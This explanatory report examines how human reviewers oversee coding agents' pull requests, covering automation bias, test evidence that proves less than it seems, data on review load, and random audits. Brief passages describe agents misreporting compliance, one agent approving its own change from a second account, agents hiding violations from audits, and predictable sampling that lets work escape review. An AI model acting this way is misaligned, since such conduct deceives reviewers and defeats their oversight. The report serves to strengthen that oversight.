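### What a reviewer opens, and when the reviewer stops

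Developers use an agent's progress updates and change summaries to decide what to review, accept or investigate further, according to studies that Yang and colleagues cite. If the refund agent's description mentions the endpoint and its tests, the colleague will probably open those files first. If the description omits a changed settings file, the file still appears in the list of changed files, but the colleague has less reason to look at it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls this risk compression. An agent may take many steps and use several data sources, but a reader of the short summary may never learn which step was decisive.

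Reviewers often stop looking once a check passes. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, looks at a change only after agents have reviewed it, when it is "something that's already been checked for obvious mistakes". This is sensible if the agents' review covered the rule, but otherwise the developer may skip a rule that nobody else has checked.

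*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming as a trade-off between effort and benefit. When the harm from a missed fault feels remote, a shallow review is the rational choice even for someone who intends to be careful. The book therefore recommends making verification easier than uncritical acceptance. For R5, the shop could provide a single command that tests the final commit by attempting a 600-dollar refund without approval.

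*Automation bias*, or relying too much on a machine's output, also leads reviewers to stop forming their own understanding of the task, so they miss errors in that output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from decision fatigue, in which repeated approval requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. Fewer requests might cure the fatigue, but they would do less for a reviewer who takes a passing check as proof of compliance.

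### What experiments on reviewers have measured

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that nearly all the oversight evidence it draws on predates agents that work for long periods. Researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions also apply to actions an agent takes by itself. If that is right, a team has no reliable figure for how many more faults its reviewers miss when the build is green. METR's maintainers judged agents' changes and *Hearsay*'s panel judged agents' logs, but neither result shows how a summary or a green build affects a reviewer's verdict. To measure that effect, researchers could plant known faults in agents' pull requests, give different groups of reviewers different evidence, and record how many faults each group caught, how long it took, and how confident its members were.

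Some researchers have watched people use older code assistants, which propose code for a programmer to accept or reject. Yang and colleagues cite two such studies. In one, by Barke and colleagues, programmers checked Copilot's suggestions by reading the code, running it and looking up documentation. In the other, by Ferdowsi and colleagues on a tool for validating AI-generated code, a participant relied on a code comment that described behavior the code didn't have. One participant can't establish an error rate, but a reviewer makes the same mistake by reading an agent's summary in place of its code.

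Better measurements exist for fact-checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied people who saw an AI prediction before making their own judgment. Participants put in less effort when the prediction was confident, which is consistent with automation bias. But they also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. A code reviewer could make both mistakes at once by skimming the refund code because the build passed, then trusting their own findings too much. The size of either effect in code review is unknown.

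### Accurate evidence for the wrong conclusion

A check can pass because it tests something other than what the rule requires. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, an article on Salesforce's engineering blog, Pandey describes a hypothetical agent that misreads an ambiguous requirement early in a large change. Everything it builds afterwards fits the misreading. The tests confirm the behavior the agent intended, the reviewer finds no major issue, the build passes, and the team discovers the mistake only after the merge.

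This scenario is hypothetical, but Pandey also describes a real ambiguity from Salesforce's work. A team was adding a control to a mobile application designer so that users could disconnect a property from its data source. Nothing in the repository established whether the system should then clear the whole value or keep any fixed text in it, so the workflow asked a person, who chose to clear everything. That decision contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, which an agent might otherwise have followed without asking.

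R5 is similarly ambiguous about whether its 500-dollar limit applies to each refund or to the whole order. The difference matters if a customer returns two 300-dollar items and the shop makes two refunds. An agent that assumes the limit applies to each refund will write both code and tests on that assumption. The tests will then pass even if the assumption is wrong, so someone has to ask the person who wrote the rule.

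An accurate test result or a human approval may also be for a different version of the code than the one the shop will merge. If the colleague approves one commit and the agent then pushes another, nobody has approved the second commit. A team can configure GitHub to dismiss earlier approvals when new commits arrive.

Large numbers can make weak evidence look strong. Pandey reports that the Salesforce feature ended with six commits, more than 4,500 passing tests and only one question to a person. The test total is good evidence that the change didn't break much of what the old tests covered, but only the few tests that would fail if the new control were wrong help a reviewer judge that control. In the shop's suite of 214 tests, perhaps one would fail if someone deleted the approval check. A report that all 214 passed is then no better evidence that the check exists than a pass from that one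 test.

A ticked checklist can add even less. An agent that writes "R1 ✓, R2 ✓" and so on in the pull request has only split the claim "all rules followed" into five parts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls the broader risk substitution, meaning that the system that acted may also produce the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence. Salesforce's workflow uses a more useful checklist, a compliance matrix that links each success criterion to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, so a reviewer can open those files and dispute the claim. The matrix still can't show that the team misunderstood a criterion when writing it down, and Pandey gives no comparison with work done without the matrix.

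Even a complete approval record does not show what the approver understood, as Zhao notes, and the approver may not be a person. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute described an agent that vouched for its own change from a second account. A reviewer who relies on an earlier approval therefore needs to know who controls the account that gave it.

Asking people for approval more often may not help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers can't reliably catch agents' errors from the outputs alone, and that people should supervise agents while they run. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that constant requests for approval lead people to consent out of habit, without much thought. A few approval requests at the points where harm is possible are probably more useful than one for every command.

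### The refund pull request from the reviewer's side

Suppose the refund agent has added the approval check, the test for a large refund without approval, and a library that produces PDF receipts. To save time, the shop's build server runs the full suite when a pull request opens and only the payment tests after each later commit. The agent opened the pull request with commit 8c21, then reworded an error message and pushed the change as the final commit, d07b. Both commits have a green mark. The pull request's description still reads "All tests pass, all rules followed."

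If rushed, the colleague might take the green mark as proof of R1 and R5, the tidy file list as proof of R2, the click in the session log as proof of R3, and the lack of customer queries in that log as proof of R4. With more time, the colleague would start from each rule and look for the record relevant to it.

| Claim | Record | Writer | Revision or period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: the agent ran the full suite on the final commit | Full test run | Build server | 8c21, not d07b | Undecidable |
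| R2: the migrations folder is unchanged | Comparison of the folder before and after | GitHub, from the agent's commits | Starting commit to d07b | Supported |
| R3: a person approved each dependency | Comparison of packages and source files; approval log | GitHub; package server | Starting commit to d07b; approval came before installation | Supported |
| R4: the agent read no customer data | Database access log; session log | Database; harness | The whole session | Undecidable |
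| R5: large refunds need a manager's approval | Trial refund of 600 dollars | The colleague | d07b | Contradicted |

**R1.** The full run is genuine, but it was on the earlier commit. The session log shows no full run after the last edit, so the agent probably broke the rule. Whether it did is undecidable because nobody has established that the log is complete. The colleague can run the full suite on d07b before deciding whether to merge.

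**R2.** The comparison prints no files. This supports the claim if the team meant that the folder should end the same as it started.

**R3.** The PDF library is the only package the agent added, and the colleague finds no outside code pasted into the source files. According to the package server's log, a signed-in person approved the same name and version before the installation.

**R4.** The database log shows no read by the agent's account. But the repository's test-data folder contains a spreadsheet of old orders with customers' names, and no independent record covers reads of that file. The colleague should say in the review that this record is missing instead of writing "no problems found".

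**R5.** The new test can detect a missing approval check, but not an approval from the wrong person. So the colleague tries a $600 refund with a cashier's name in the approval field, and the refund goes through. This one refund contradicts the claim, whatever the build server reported.

The sentence in the description is therefore false, although the agent may have believed it. The colleague could have learned this sooner by starting with R5, because a violation there would do the most damage and a counterexample takes a few minutes to find. Once that refund goes through, the colleague can send the change back without settling R1 or R4.

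### What happens to review when pull requests double

The colleague's careful review takes far longer than a glance at the green mark, and many teams now have more changes to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

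The company reached its goal after ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. Across the whole company, pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but reviewers by only 1.5, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

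| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Combined with the growth in volume, the shares suggest that about four times as many pull requests now go through without a written comment in a human review. A reviewer may read a good change carefully and approve it without comment, but neither He and colleagues nor the company can tell from the record which approvals followed a careful reading.

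The usual measures of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (*reverts*) declined slightly. A manager could easily conclude from these figures that lighter review had not harmed quality.

Flat revert rates are weak evidence for that conclusion. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault and traces it to that change. An agent that reads customer data without permission leaves no fault in the product, so the violation would never lead to a revert. Developers may also repair a bad change with a further edit instead of undoing it. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They call the test coarse because they lacked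 data on which files changed.

The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, so the share of pull requests reverted fell even though the number of reverts went up. Better code could also have offset worse review. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and note that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so its output probably increased more than it would at most firms.

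The totals probably overstate how much reviewers neglect AI-written changes in particular. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review after the mandate. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations and finds that humans review AI-written pull requests less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may reflect which contributors use AI heavily more than how reviewers treat the code.

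In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents also drew more comments on average than people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, though it also cites a study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all. The evidence on speed conflicts. Agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, but He and colleagues found a delay. Developers may give agents simpler tasks, which would shorten agents' average merge time in a comparison that doesn't adjust for author and size.

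Reviewers' total workload seems to be the more serious problem. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests has less time for each, whoever wrote them.

### Reading everything or reading a random sample

A team that can't review every change well must either review them all quickly or review a few thoroughly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer has ten hours a week for 100 changes. Spending six minutes on each catches 10% of rule violations. Spending 40 minutes on each of 15 randomly chosen changes catches 70% of the violations in those 15, which is about the same share of all violations (10.5%).

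The reviewer can also use the random sample to estimate how often the agent breaks rules. If a careful review finds no violation in 15 randomly chosen changes, the true rate of detectable violations could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. After ten such weeks without a violation, that upper limit falls to about 2%. A quick look at every change provides no such estimate, because the reviewer doesn't know how many violations they missed. But sampling doesn't find violations in the 85 changes that nobody opened, and the faulty refund endpoint could easily be one of them.

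In a 2026 working paper, described in Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, Joshua Gans and Richard Holden present an economic model in which an agent can take an unauthorized action and spend effort hiding it. Rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if three conditions hold: evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent doesn't learn beforehand whether an audit will follow, and the provider can build a strong enough penalty into the agent's objective.

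A simpler calculation than theirs shows why the surviving evidence matters. Let *g* be what the agent gains from an undetected violation, *P* the penalty for a detected one, *s* the share of changes audited and *d* the chance that an audit detects the violation. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

s × d × P > (1 − s × d) × g

With 15% of changes audited and a 70% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed about 8.5 times the gain. If the agent can hide enough evidence to cut the chance of detection to 7%, the penalty has to exceed about 94 times the gain. If it can erase all the evidence, that chance is zero and no penalty is large enough.

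In Gans and Holden's model, more audits deter some violations but also give agents that still break the rules more reason to hide it. If a team increases its audits and finds fewer violations, its agents may be breaking the rules less often or hiding violations better.

The model is theoretical and uses no data from real agents. Its condition about penalties also applies to whoever sets the agent's objective. An online shop that rents a coding agent doesn't train it, and rejecting a pull request may not count as a penalty in the model's sense. For the shop, random review is mainly a way to measure compliance.

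The agent shouldn't choose the sample of its work that a human reviews. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), researchers told AI models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, at random. When the requests had no identifiers, four models selected none of 384. In other tests that gave them no source of randomness, they selected a request in 78 of 2,304 answers, and every choice followed a pattern in the request's identifier, such as a number divisible by 100. Someone who knew the pattern and controlled the identifiers could avoid review. The shop should draw the sample after the agent has finished the work, using an ordinary random number generator that the agent doesn't control.

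Reviewers could instead concentrate on changes that look risky. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study, the best policy was to accept the AI's answer where it was confident and send uncertain cases to people. That policy depends on how well confidence tracks accuracy, and the failed runs that Advani examined often ended with a confident claim of success. A coding agent's own confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding which changes to skip.

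People also misjudge which changes are risky. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project merges almost nothing without review. Among projects that do merge changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Test changes determine what a passing result means on every later pull request, but they may look harmless because customers never run them. If an agent weakened the approval test in an unreviewed change last month, a colleague reviewing the refund code this month would see it pass the weakened test.

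He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The shop could require a full review of any change to payments, tests or build settings, and review a random sample of the rest.
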